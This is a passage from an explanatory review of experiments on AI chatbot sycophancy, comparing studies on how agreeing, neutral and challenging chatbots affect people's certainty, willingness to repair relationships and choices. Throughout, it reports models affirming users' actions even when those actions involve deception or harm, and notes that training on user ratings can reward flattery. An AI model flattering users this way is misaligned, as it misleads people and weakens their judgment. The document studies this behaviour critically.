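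The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. The team recruited people who remembered a conflict "very similar" to one of four examples, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner, or leaving a sibling off a party list. The team turned away about half of the volunteers because they had no such memory. The remaining 800 discussed their own conflict with a live chatbot for eight rounds.

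Both chatbots in the third experiment ran on GPT-4o with hidden instructions. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both had to stay polite and empathic. The second chatbot opposed users as automatically as the first supported them, although Cheng and colleagues call it "non-sycophantic". The researchers chose conflicts in which either party might have a point, so the second chatbot probably told some participants they were in the wrong when they weren't.

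Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right. They also rated three statements about repair: that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The team averaged these three ratings into one score. Participants then rated the AI's reply, their trust in the AI, and how likely they were to use it again for similar questions.

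### How far the two groups differed

In all three experiments, participants who got the agreeing chatbot were more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who got the challenging one. The table shows the difference in average ratings, in points on the seven-point scale, with the published percentage in brackets.

| | Prepared dilemma, reply warm or flat (804 people) | Prepared dilemma, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
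|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The percentages express the difference between the groups as a share of the challenged group's average. In the live chat, the difference of 1.04 points was 25%, so the challenged group averaged about 4.2 out of 7 and the other group about 5.2. The percentage depends on how the researchers numbered the answers. If they had numbered the same scale from 0 to 6, the same difference would have been 33%. The points are therefore a better guide to the size of the effect than the "25% more convinced" that WYSU's *AI's a suck up* (2026) and other outlets reported.

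The effects were much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which they knew far more about than the chatbot did. Participants who imagined a stranger's quarrel had little to go on except the text and the reply. They also had to write a message to the other person explaining why they were right or wrong before giving their ratings, which may have led some to repeat the verdict they had just read. The live chat is the better guide to ordinary use, and a full point on a seven-point scale is still a substantial difference after one conversation.

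In an exploratory analysis of the messages rather than the ratings, 75% of people who had received a challenging reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeing one. One possible reason is that the agreeing chatbot in the live chats brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the challenging chatbot did so much more often.

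Neither a warm tone nor the label on the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The result for the label bears on the idea that the Michigan participants discounted the challenge because it came from a machine. Cheng's participants trusted an adviser less and were less keen to return to it when they believed it was an AI, yet the gap between the effects of agreement and challenge was not significantly smaller. People can evidently be influenced by an adviser even when they have a low opinion of it. However, judging by the published margins of error, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point between the two labels.

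### Agreement or challenge

These experiments show that it matters whether a person talks to a chatbot that agrees with them or one that challenges them. They can't show whether agreement made people surer or challenge made them less sure, because every participant talked to one of the two and none rated their conviction before the AI replied.

If people in the live chat would have rated themselves 4.2 without talking to anyone, agreement alone accounts for the one-point difference, which would fit the Michigan result. If they would have rated themselves 5.2, the challenge alone accounts for it. Any figure in between would mean that both contributed. The published ratings fit all of these possibilities equally well, so the design doesn't support the claim that people "became more convinced" after talking to the agreeing chatbot.

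Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They report that participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval, which makes a truly neutral chatbot hard to build. A group that received no reply would have avoided this problem.

Some of the same researchers added a neutral chatbot in a later study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, many of them involving a questionable choice, such as ending a friendship. The team used a second processing step to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

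After these conversations, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who had talked to the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who had talked to the neutral one. In a separate experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with a chatbot. A single conversation with the agreeing chatbot did not lead them to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one.

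Both results suggest that much of the gap in the *Science* experiments arose because being challenged lowered people's conviction, whereas the Michigan study seems to show the opposite. But the evidence is indirect. As the previous section explains, one significant and one non-significant comparison don't establish that the neutral group was closer to the agreeing group than to the challenged one. If people hear neutrality as approval, the neutral chatbot may also have raised their certainty. People can also feel in the right without blaming the other person, since they may think both sides behaved reasonably. In another of the team's experiments, people rated the agreeing chatbot higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next, so agreement may well have some effect of its own.

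### Why sycophancy might pay

Participants liked the agreeing chatbot better. In the live chat, those who used it rated its replies 0.46 points higher than the challenged group did, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 0.61 points higher (13%), both on seven-point scales. Their trust in its competence was 0.43 points higher (8%) and their trust in its integrity 0.45 points higher (9%), on a scale from 0 to 7.

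Cheng and colleagues use these ratings to argue that incentives favor sycophancy. They repeat the familiar point that training on people's preferences can reward agreement, and add that agreement also brings users back, which gives companies a commercial reason not to reduce it. "The very feature that causes harm also drives engagement", they write. They conclude that the market is unlikely to solve the problem, and propose that regulators require sycophancy tests before a model is released.

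The weakest part of the argument is the evidence that users prefer sycophancy. It comes from a comparison with a chatbot instructed to find the user morally at fault, and people might dislike that chatbot without wanting flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this more fairly by letting 500 people try an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The agreeing chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. This result makes the preference more credible, although another experiment, described later, found the opposite. All of these experiments relied on choices or intentions stated during a study, and none tracked whether people came back.

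Companies also have reasons to limit sycophancy. According to The Decoder, OpenAI withdrew an excessively sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025 and admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. The episode supports the claim that user ratings can push a model towards flattery, but also shows that a company may withdraw a change when the flattery is obvious.

Users may never complain about subtler agreement. One model was asked about a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. It replied that the behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The Stanford researchers report that participants found both kinds of chatbot equally objective, and suggest that they couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The evidence for this is thin. In the 2025 version of the paper,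 it consists of how often people happened to mention objectivity when writing about the chatbot, which was 7% in one group and 8% in the other. A firmer result is that participants who rated their adviser as more objective were also more affected by its agreement.

Researchers outside the team mostly shared its concern. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told WYSU that developers may not intend to build flatterers, but training a model to be helpful and harmless can accidentally make it a people-pleaser. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University told Scientific American that the measured rates are probably "a bit of a floor", partly because Calacci's research found that sycophancy grows as a conversation gets longer. Calacci also pointed out that small changes in wording can flip a model's moral verdict, which is a reason to distrust any single rate but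 doesn't show that the true rate is higher.

Meng cautioned that a less sycophantic chatbot might also seem less empathic and be less pleasant to use. Cheng and colleagues replied that warmth and agreement can be separated, because a friendly tone did not explain the effects in their experiments. A developer could in principle keep a chatbot's friendly tone while making it agree less, though their participants still rated the agreeing replies higher.

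The social psychologist Anat Perry wrote a commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026), that *Science* published with the study. In it, Perry was more concerned about what happens outside the chat. Perry told *Scientific American* that friction with other people is unpleasant but teaches us how to live with them, and that a chatbot that always approves keeps us from learning this. The three-week experiment is a first test of this idea. At the end, people with the agreeing chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend significantly less time with others.

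## Experiments that compare agreeing and challenging chatbots

Unlike the Stanford experiments, a set of experiments on political views included a control group and collected ratings before and after the conversation, so it can separate the effect of agreement from the effect of a challenge.

### Whether a challenge lowers certainty

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 people in the US rated their support for gun control and how certain they were about it, talked briefly to GPT-4o, and then rated both again. The researchers divided them into four groups, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. One group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and another talked to one instructed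 to question them. A third group talked to GPT-4o without special instructions. The control group discussed owning dogs and cats.

The second experiment repeated the procedure with 1,019 people, a newer model (GPT-5) and three other subjects: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Agreement made people more certain and their attitudes more extreme, meaning further from the middle of the scale. Disagreement had the opposite effects. Iyer reports that the agreeing chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and extremity by 2.68, while the disagreeing one lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group. Iyer gives no figure for the fall in certainty, so we can't tell from these numbers whether agreement changed certainty more than disagreement did.

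A challenge can therefore lower certainty. The Michigan study did not find this effect, but the two results may differ less than they appear to. If the challenge in that study lowered confidence by 2.28 points out of 100, the study had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting the fall, assuming as before that 241 people were challenged and that change scores had a standard deviation of 15 points.

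In the news report *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines*, Landymore (2026) contradicts the researchers' own summary, writing that the disagreeable chatbot "wasn't able to really move the needle" on political beliefs. The researchers' summary is the better authority. Landymore may have been thinking of only one experiment, or may have considered a two-point change too small to mention.

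*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of everyday tasks, reported how often people's confidence fell, which an average doesn't show. It fell in 13.9% of discussions with a chatbot that had an "objective" persona and in 3.6% of discussions with a baseline version. After statistical adjustment, the odds of a fall were about five times as high with the objective chatbot, with a margin of error from about two times to nearly 14.

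Falls were much more common with the objective chatbot, but 86% of its discussions produced no fall. If the Michigan participants behaved in the same way, the average would change little. For example, if 13.9% of the people challenged each dropped 20 points on a 100-point scale and nobody else moved, the average would fall by 2.8 points, close to the smallest change the study could reliably detect.

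### Facts and bare disagreement

The disagreeing chatbot had more effect on political questions than on interpersonal dilemmas. This may be because a chatbot can tell someone something new about gun deaths or the cost of healthcare, but its only information about a quarrel is what the user has typed.

In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, which bears on this difference, 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some chatbots supplied facts about the topic while agreeing or disagreeing, and others only validated or disagreed. Agreeing chatbots that supplied facts left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeing ones that did so. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots supplied no facts. The researchers concluded that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

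If facts account for most of a chatbot's persuasive effect, a challenge in an invented dilemma should have little effect, because the participant has already read all the facts. This supports the idea that the Michigan participants held firm because the AI offered a different ranking of values and no new information, but it doesn't explain the rise after agreement.

Facts alone also don't easily explain the Stanford results. Cheng and colleagues found a gap of a full point on a seven-point scale when people discussed their own conflicts, even though the chatbot had no independent information about them. The different type of question may be one reason. People who wonder whether they behaved badly may treat someone else's approval as evidence, whereas few people need a chatbot's approval to support gun control. The chatbot can also point out how the other person might have felt, which may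 work like a new fact even though the user could have thought of it.

The lack of a difference when the chatbots gave no facts is also weaker evidence than the difference found when they did. If the researchers divided the 1,183 people evenly among a control group and the four kinds of chatbot, each group had about 237 people. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a modest effect of agreement without facts.

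### How people judge a chatbot that disagrees

Participants in the political experiments saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both kinds to take a side. People seem to notice one-sidedness mainly when it goes against them. Similarly, the Michigan participants found a challenging AI more machine-like than an agreeing one.

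People called the disagreeing chatbots biased, but the chatbots still made them less certain. In the Stanford experiments, too, chatbots affected people who had a poor opinion of them. This counts against the idea that the Michigan participants discounted the AI entirely. People may still partly discount a disagreeing chatbot, and might have moved further if they had thought it fair.

Participants also rated themselves against the average person on traits including intelligence, empathy, kindness and being well informed. Many people already rate themselves above average on such traits, and talking to an agreeing chatbot raised the ratings further. According to Landymore, the disagreeing chatbot lowered them.

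People in these conversations came away with a higher opinion of their kindness after hearing that they were right about politics. If the same thing happens when people ask for relationship advice, it could affect more than the choice they asked about, because someone who has just been reassured of their empathy has less reason to suspect that they misread a partner. None of the political experiments tested this.

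People also preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to interact with them, which matches the Stanford team's findings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* adds a comparison with a chatbot meant to be objective rather than to find fault. Participants were less satisfied with it than with the baseline version or either of two sycophantic ones. They also felt less respected by it, rating it 3.66 for respect on average, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. So people can dislike a chatbot for withholding approval, even if it isn't instructed to condemn them. An objective manner may also seem cold, which could explain part of the lower rating. Still, people talked to the objective chatbot for about as long, averaging 3.57 exchanges per discussion against 3.28 with the most sycophantic version.

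### Where an ordinary chatbot falls

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice use it as the developer released it, without instructions to agree or disagree. The 11 models in the Stanford study affirmed users' actions far more often than people did, and Iyer points out that they did so even when users mentioned manipulation, deception or other harm to a relationship.

When people ask about relationships, an ordinary chatbot's answer is therefore more likely to resemble the agreeing response in the Michigan study than the challenging one.

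The results were different in the political experiments. The researchers had predicted that GPT-4o without special instructions would make attitudes more extreme, but they found no significant increase. In the number-guessing experiment by Batista and Griffiths, by contrast, an unmodified chatbot inflated confidence about as much as a sycophantic one. How much an ordinary chatbot agrees with the user probably depends on the subject as well as the model. Developers have more reason to make a chatbot careful about abortion or gun control, where taking sides would bring complaints, than about a sister's birthday party.

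### Agreement by staying silent

A chatbot can also protect a user's existing view without endorsing it. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to respect. People have a "positive face", the wish for approval, and a "negative face", the wish to be left free to decide. Face-saving means protecting either one.

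Ryu and colleagues treat sycophancy as excessive face-saving. In its active form, the chatbot praises the user's choice, which it might call courageous, and criticizes the alternatives. In its passive form, it avoids disagreement and keeps reminding the user that the decision is theirs. It might say, for example, that whatever they choose is valid.

The 31 participants considered three dilemmas. In one, a friend confesses to a hit-and-run that left a child disabled, and an innocent man is now on trial for it. In another, the participant sees a friend's fiancé checking into a hotel with another woman three months before the wedding. The third sets a homeless sibling's needs against the participant's savings for a marriage.

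For each dilemma, participants chose between two options, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and gave a reason. They then discussed the choice with GPT-4o and rated their confidence again. GPT-4o used a different style for each participant's three dilemmas, either active, passive or neutral. The researchers varied which style went with which dilemma, so that a difference between styles would not simply reflect some dilemmas being harder than others.

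The neutral chatbot analysed the advantages and disadvantages of both options and sometimes argued for the one the participant had rejected. It was therefore more demanding than a chatbot that merely takes no side but, unlike the challenging chatbots in other experiments, it did not consistently argue against the user.

After each conversation, participants also answered ten questions about "actively open-minded thinking", such as whether they had considered that they might be wrong.

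| | Active | Passive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in confidence (0–100 scale) | 9.0 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| Considered other views and being wrong (1–7) | 4.09 | 4.29 | 5.18 |
| Chatbot seemed actively supportive (1–7) | 6.42 | 5.07 | 3.87 |
| Chatbot seemed objective (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.94 | 4.71 |

Confidence rose with every style, but significantly more with the two sycophantic ones. The passive chatbot gave no verdict, yet it raised confidence almost as much as the active one. Some participants took the lack of a verdict as approval, which fits the Stanford team's remark that people often read neutral replies that way. Most, however, found the passive chatbot insincere. One complained of "no sincerity" in being told that any choice was up to them.

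The neutral chatbot made people uncomfortable at first. One participant didn't enjoy being asked repeatedly "have you thought about this". Later in the interviews, participants called the same questions useful. They felt they had looked at the dilemma from more sides, and one compared the chatbot to a real friend, who can tell you that you aren't convincing. Some of the discomfort may have come from the chatbot's tone. It was instructed to give "cold analysis", while the active chatbot was instructed to be warm, so the two differed in friendliness as well as in agreement.

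These participants also judged the active chatbot to be less objective than the neutral one. In the political experiments, people who talked to a single chatbot saw the agreeing kind as unbiased. A likely reason for the difference is that Ryu's participants saw all three styles and could compare them. If so, people may recognize sycophancy once they have seen an alternative, though ordinary users of one chatbot rarely get that comparison.

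### What a sample of 31 can support

The sample of 31 people is small, but the design compares each participant with themselves, so it matters less that some people are generally more confident than others. The formula used for the Michigan study gives 2.80 ÷ √31, or about 0.50, so this experiment could reliably detect an average difference between two styles of about half a standard deviation. The standard deviation here measures how much that difference varies from person to person.

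This is enough to make a large effect credible, but not to measure it precisely. Small studies that find a significant difference also tend to overestimate it, because chance has often made the difference large enough to be significant. The 9.0-point rise for active sycophancy should not be read as a forecast for other users.

Studying what makes people change their choice would take many more participants, because they rarely did so in this study. The 31 participants had three conversations each and changed their choice in three of the 93 sessions (3.2%). If the sessions are treated as independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Three changes are also too few to show whether one chatbot style changed more minds than another.

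The study also can't rule out that a chatbot's style affects how responsible people feel for their decision. The differences in responsibility just missed significance (p = 0.051), and the researchers calculated that the study had low power for this outcome. They nevertheless took the result as a sign that participants kept a steady sense of agency.

The experiment had no group that spent the time without a chatbot, so part of every rise in confidence may have come from thinking about the dilemma for longer. Confidence rose about four points more with the sycophantic styles than with the neutral one, and only that difference is clearly due to the style. All the conversations were in Korean, and all participants were experienced AI users aged 20 to 41. People in other places may expect more or less disagreement from an adviser.

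The measurements also don't establish that sycophancy "reduced" open-minded thinking. Participants answered questions about it only after each conversation, so the neutral chatbot may have made them more open-minded while the sycophantic ones had no effect.

The survey questions probably favoured the neutral chatbot. One item was whether participants had been able to learn from challenging questions, and the active chatbot asked hardly any. A low score on that item partly reflects the conversation and is weak evidence of the person's state of mind. Other items are better evidence, because someone can consider being wrong even while a chatbot praises them.

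A sample of this size is most useful for its interviews, which can reveal reasons the researchers had not thought to ask about, though not how common each reason is. For example, one participant said that people who had already made up their minds would feel lighter if the chatbot gave them "some rationalization logic". Participants preferred the neutral chatbot when they were unsure. People may therefore want different things from a chatbot at different points in a decision, and an experiment that measured only which chatbot they like best would miss this.

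### Thinking more without choosing differently

Participants in the Korean study considered the option they had rejected more seriously with the neutral chatbot, according to interviews and questions about open-mindedness. They still nearly always kept the choice they had started with.

Confidence is also a poor measure of how much someone has thought. One participant said that answering the neutral chatbot's challenges had made their thoughts "more concrete" and made them more confident. Another felt more comfortable after the active chatbot confirmed that their choice wasn't wrong. Both could have moved the confidence slider up by five points, though only the first had faced an objection and answered it.

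More thought can also improve a decision without reversing it. Suppose someone decides to tell a friend about seeing the friend's fiancé at the hotel. A chatbot asks how the friend might take the news and whether there could be an innocent explanation. The person still decides to tell the friend, but plans to do it in private and describe what they saw without calling it an affair. A study that offers only the options of telling or not telling would record no change.

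The same pattern could explain the Michigan result. But a challenge can prompt thought without usually doing so. People who answer objections may also be getting better at defending a bad choice, and would probably describe that as refining their position.

To tell the difference, researchers could ask participants to write the best case for the option they rejected, before and after the conversation. Judges who didn't know which chatbot each person had used could then score how well each version represents that option. Someone who had only become better at defending their choice would show little improvement, while someone who had taken the objection seriously should be able to state it more fairly, even if they still disagreed with it.

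## An experiment in which sycophantic advice moderated choices

Partial changes of mind are easier to see when people answer on a slider than when they pick one of two options. John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann mostly used sliders in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an experiment in which 1,510 US adults made decisions such as how much money to give away. The chatbot favoured whatever each person was leaning towards, but people who talked to it made more moderate choices, on average, than people who didn't.

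### How the experiment worked

Each participant completed 10 tasks, which the researchers picked at random from a set of 30. In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers doubled the amount sent, but there was a 10% chance that it would be lost. In other tasks, participants estimated a tax bill, split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or said how much the government should spend to cure a disease. Seven tasks had an objectively correct answer, and eight raised moral or social concerns. In 24 of the 30, the decision could affect someone's pay.

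Participants first said which of two options they leaned toward, such as "send little or nothing" or "send a substantial amount". On about a third of the tasks, chosen at random, they then made their final decision immediately. On the rest, they talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2 before deciding. The researchers supplied an editable opening message that stated which way the participant leaned. After the final decision, participants rated how certain they were.

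The researchers used two versions of the chatbot. The ordinary version had instructions to be friendly and brief, in the style of products like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward and the reasons they gave.

To measure the slant, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, record which arguments came up in each conversation. Of the points the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the person's leaning. On average, it also agreed with people and flattered them in all 30 tasks. But the slant was mild. When research assistants rated a sample of the conversations from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral, the ordinary chatbot averaged 5.8 for agreement and 5.4 for flattery. Claude gave the same conversations higher scores, 7.5 and 6.3.

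### How far choices moved

The researchers looked at the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions, and compared its size with and without a chatbot:

change in gap = (gap after talking to the chatbot) − (gap without a chatbot)

With invented numbers for the giving task, the calculation looks like this:

| | Leaned towards sending a lot | Leaned towards sending little | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
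| Average sent without a chatbot | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Average sent after the chatbot | $1.90 | $1.10 | $0.80 |

The gap shrinks by 20 cents. If choices made without a chatbot have a standard deviation of $1.00, the change is −0.20 standard deviations. Expressing every task in standard deviations lets the researchers average results measured in dollars, percentages and hours. They first called a shrinking gap "depolarization" and switched to "convergence" in a November 2026 revision.

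The real result was close to this example. Without a chatbot, the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Both groups moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though many of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be strong evidence on their own.

Participants initially gave only a direction, not a figure, so the experiment can't show how far any one person moved or how many switched sides. The two groups also remained well apart after the advice.

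Three tasks offered only two options, which probably made the effect look larger than it was. A person who would almost certainly have cooperated can only move towards not cooperating, so even random changes look like moderation. When the researchers replaced the choices in these tasks with ratings of how certain people were that one option was right, the overall effect fell by about a third, to 0.14 standard deviations, which is still nearly four standard errors from zero.

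### What experts predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 84.7% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. When asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect choices, 82.3% wrongly predicted that it would push the two groups further apart.

Even among the experts who predicted moderation, most were wrong about the reason. Nearly three-quarters of them thought sycophancy would backfire, so that more flattery would produce more moderation. Only six of the 249 experts expected advice to moderate choices and sycophancy to reduce this effect.

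With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of points that supported the person's leaning rose to 77%, and the moderating effect almost disappeared. The gap shrank by 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change. The difference between the two chatbots' effects was highly significant.

The extra sycophancy therefore influenced people in the direction the experts had feared. Conversations with the two chatbots lasted equally long, but only the ordinary chatbot had a clear effect, so having time to think during a conversation cannot alone explain why people became more moderate.

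The added instruction mattered much more with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4o. When told to build people's confidence, GPT-4o still moderated their choices, by 0.12 standard deviations, but GPT-5.2 did not moderate them.

### Why slanted advice can still moderate

A chatbot that mostly supports a person can still mention something they hadn't considered. In one task, three strangers each decided how much of $3 to put into a shared fund. One participant who leaned towards contributing little talked to the ordinary chatbot, which said that holding back was tempting but could leave the group with less, and suggested 40–50% as a compromise. The participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning contributed nothing after the more sycophantic chatbot encouraged them to trust their instincts. The researchers picked these conversations as illustrations, so they show how moderation might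 happen but not how often it did.

In the first version of the paper, Conlon and Schwardmann suggested that someone who leans one way has probably overlooked some arguments on the other side, so those arguments could have enough extra influence to outweigh the advice's slant.

The analysis in the revised version does not support this. Each extra supporting point was associated with a gap 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each extra opposing point with a gap 0.24 standard deviations narrower. If anything, opposing points counted for slightly less. The ordinary chatbot also raised more supporting points than opposing ones, so if people had simply added up the points on each side, the two groups should have moved apart.

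The revised explanation is that people expect a friendly chatbot to take their side and allow for it. Suppose the two groups in the giving task would otherwise send $2.00 and $1.00, and the chatbot's information points to $1.50. The chatbot shifts its advice 30 cents towards the user's preference, so it recommends $1.80 to one group and $1.20 to the other. If both groups know about the shift, they undo it and treat the advice as $1.50. If they give that advice a weight of 0.2, they move a fifth of the way towards it and send $1.90 and $1.10.

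In the researchers' model, the general result is

change in gap = *w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

where *w* is the weight of advice. In the example, the slant is exactly what people expected, so the change is 0.2 × (0 − $1.00), or −20 cents. If the chatbot instead shades its advice by 80 cents while people still expect 30, the change is 0.2 × (2 × $0.50 − $1.00), which is zero. People mistake the unexpected part of the slant for evidence, and this cancels the moderating effect. That is roughly what happened with the more sycophantic chatbot.

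However, the same formula shows that choices can moderate even if people don't recognize the flattery. If they expect no slant and take the advice of $1.80 and $1.20 at face value, the gap still shrinks, by 8 cents. Advice pulls people towards the middle whenever it is milder than what they were planning to do. The main result is therefore only weak evidence that users allow for sycophancy.

Other evidence on whether people knowingly correct for sycophancy is mixed. People who used AI at least weekly moderated their choices much more than people who used it less, by 0.29 standard deviations compared with 0.07. Experience may have taught them how much to discount the advice, but they also found the conversations more useful, so they may just have given the advice more weight. People who named sycophancy as one of AI's drawbacks moderated their choices no more than anyone else, which counts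 against the idea that people correct for it knowingly.

There is better evidence that the chatbot supplied useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot than without it. The two groups were also closer together in conversations where the chatbot made more checkable claims or gave a figure near the correct answer. These last comparisons are less reliable because the researchers did not control what came up in each conversation. Participants who asked better questions may have both received more facts and been more willing to adjust.

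### Whether users and companies want more sycophancy

The Stanford team argued that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy because users like it and come back for it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether users would reward even more sycophancy. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task, knowing that the researchers would act on some of these choices.

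People liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference was only marginally significant. All three differences are tiny, but they make it unlikely that people strongly wanted extra flattery. The model made a bigger difference, as participants asked for GPT-5.2 again about five percentage points more often than GPT-4o.

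This is consistent with the Stanford finding, which came from a comparison with a chatbot that criticized the user. People may well prefer agreement to criticism but want no more agreement than an ordinary chatbot gives them. Companies might already have adjusted their models to match that preference. If so, user demand would help explain why chatbots are sycophantic, even though it isn't making them more so.

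The lack of a substantial trend across released models fits this interpretation. In the July version of the paper, each of 54 other models from eight companies raised more supporting points than opposing ones, but the small increase in this slant since 2024 was not statistically significant. Even if the increase were real and continued, models would take about ten years to become as slanted as the more sycophantic chatbot. The November revision extended the comparison to 102 models from 17 companies, with a similar result.

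The test covered only first replies to questions about these 30 tasks, most of them economic. A model could have become more flattering about people's relationships without affecting these results. A three-minute conversation in a paid study is also a poor guide to what keeps someone using a chatbot for months.

### How far this contradicts the Michigan result

In the Michigan study, a chatbot's agreement made people surer of the choice they had made, while in this experiment a sycophantic chatbot drew people away from their first leaning. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because choices and confidence can change separately. This experiment measured both. The table shows the difference that each chatbot made compared with no chatbot, in standard deviations.

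| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between the two groups' confidence that the answer lay in a given direction | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Certainty about the final choice, tasks without a correct answer | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

Participants' certainty about their final choice, the measure closest to the one in the Michigan study, rose with both chatbots. On tasks without a correct answer, it rose significantly more with the more sycophantic one. Certainty may have risen partly because participants spent three more minutes on the problem, but that can't explain the difference between the chatbots. Although the experiment seems to contradict the Michigan finding that agreement raises confidence, this result supports it.

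Someone can become more moderate and more certain at the same time. A person who meant to send $2.00 might settle on $1.90 after the conversation and feel surer that $1.90 is right. If the only options had been "send a lot" and "send little", researchers would have seen only the rise in confidence.

The more sycophantic chatbot also made people surer of the direction they had first leaned in, although their choices were no more extreme than those of people without a chatbot. The increase of 0.12 in the table combines the two groups, so each group moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot seemed to lower this confidence slightly, but the drop was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and people.

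The advice was also more mixed than in the Michigan study, where the AI either agreed with participants or challenged them. Across the tasks in this experiment, each additional percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with a gap between the two groups about 0.011 standard deviations wider. The ordinary chatbot's figure was 62%, and the moderating effect would disappear at around 81%. At 100%, the two groups would move about 0.2 standard deviations further apart than without a chatbot. This is a rough extrapolation because it assumes that the relationship stays the same up to 100%, but it fits the political experiments, in which an ordinary chatbot did not significantly change how extreme people's attitudes were and one instructed to agree made them more extreme.

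The two studies' results on disagreement are harder to reconcile. In this experiment, opposing points were associated with more moderate choices, whereas a challenge in the Michigan study did not significantly lower confidence. The results may differ because a slider can record small concessions. Someone can send ten cents less after hearing a good objection without feeling any less sure of their general approach. This seems likelier than the possibility that people accept objections more easily from a chatbot that otherwise supports them, since opposing points had about the same effect however many supporting points came with them.

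Moderation might also depend on the kind of decision. For this comparison, the researchers used the certainty ratings for the three two-option tasks:

| Kind of task | Change in gap with the ordinary chatbot | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Has a correct answer | −0.18 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Has no correct answer | −0.13 | −0.21 to −0.04 |
| Moral | −0.07 | −0.21 to +0.07 |
| Not moral | −0.16 | −0.25 to −0.07 |

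Sycophantic advice moderated choices even when, as in the Michigan dilemmas, there was no correct answer. The effect on moral tasks is less clear. The estimate for them was less than half that for the other tasks, and it is compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as the average. The difference between moral and other tasks was not significant. One of the eight moral tasks, about paying to offset carbon emissions, had mislabelled buttons for the first leaning, but leaving it out did not change the overall result.

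The gap on moral tasks seemed to widen slightly with the more sycophantic chatbot, by 0.08 standard deviations, but this too could easily be due to chance.

Even a precise result for these moral tasks might not hold for the Michigan dilemmas. The tasks were about sharing money with strangers, being honest with an anonymous customer, or supporting a public policy. None involved a partner or friend whom the participant would have to face afterwards, and the chatbot could often contribute a calculation or a fact about the rules. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could influence people more when their identity or self-image is at stake, and they cite the Stanford team's work on personal conflicts as a sign of this.

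## When a chatbot does change people's minds

Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot mostly took people's side and moved their views slightly. Other researchers have had an AI argue against a participant's belief, or have supplied advice that conflicted with what the participant would otherwise have done, and many people moved towards the AI's position. The differences between these cases and the Michigan dilemmas suggest what makes a challenge persuasive.

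### Talking people out of false beliefs

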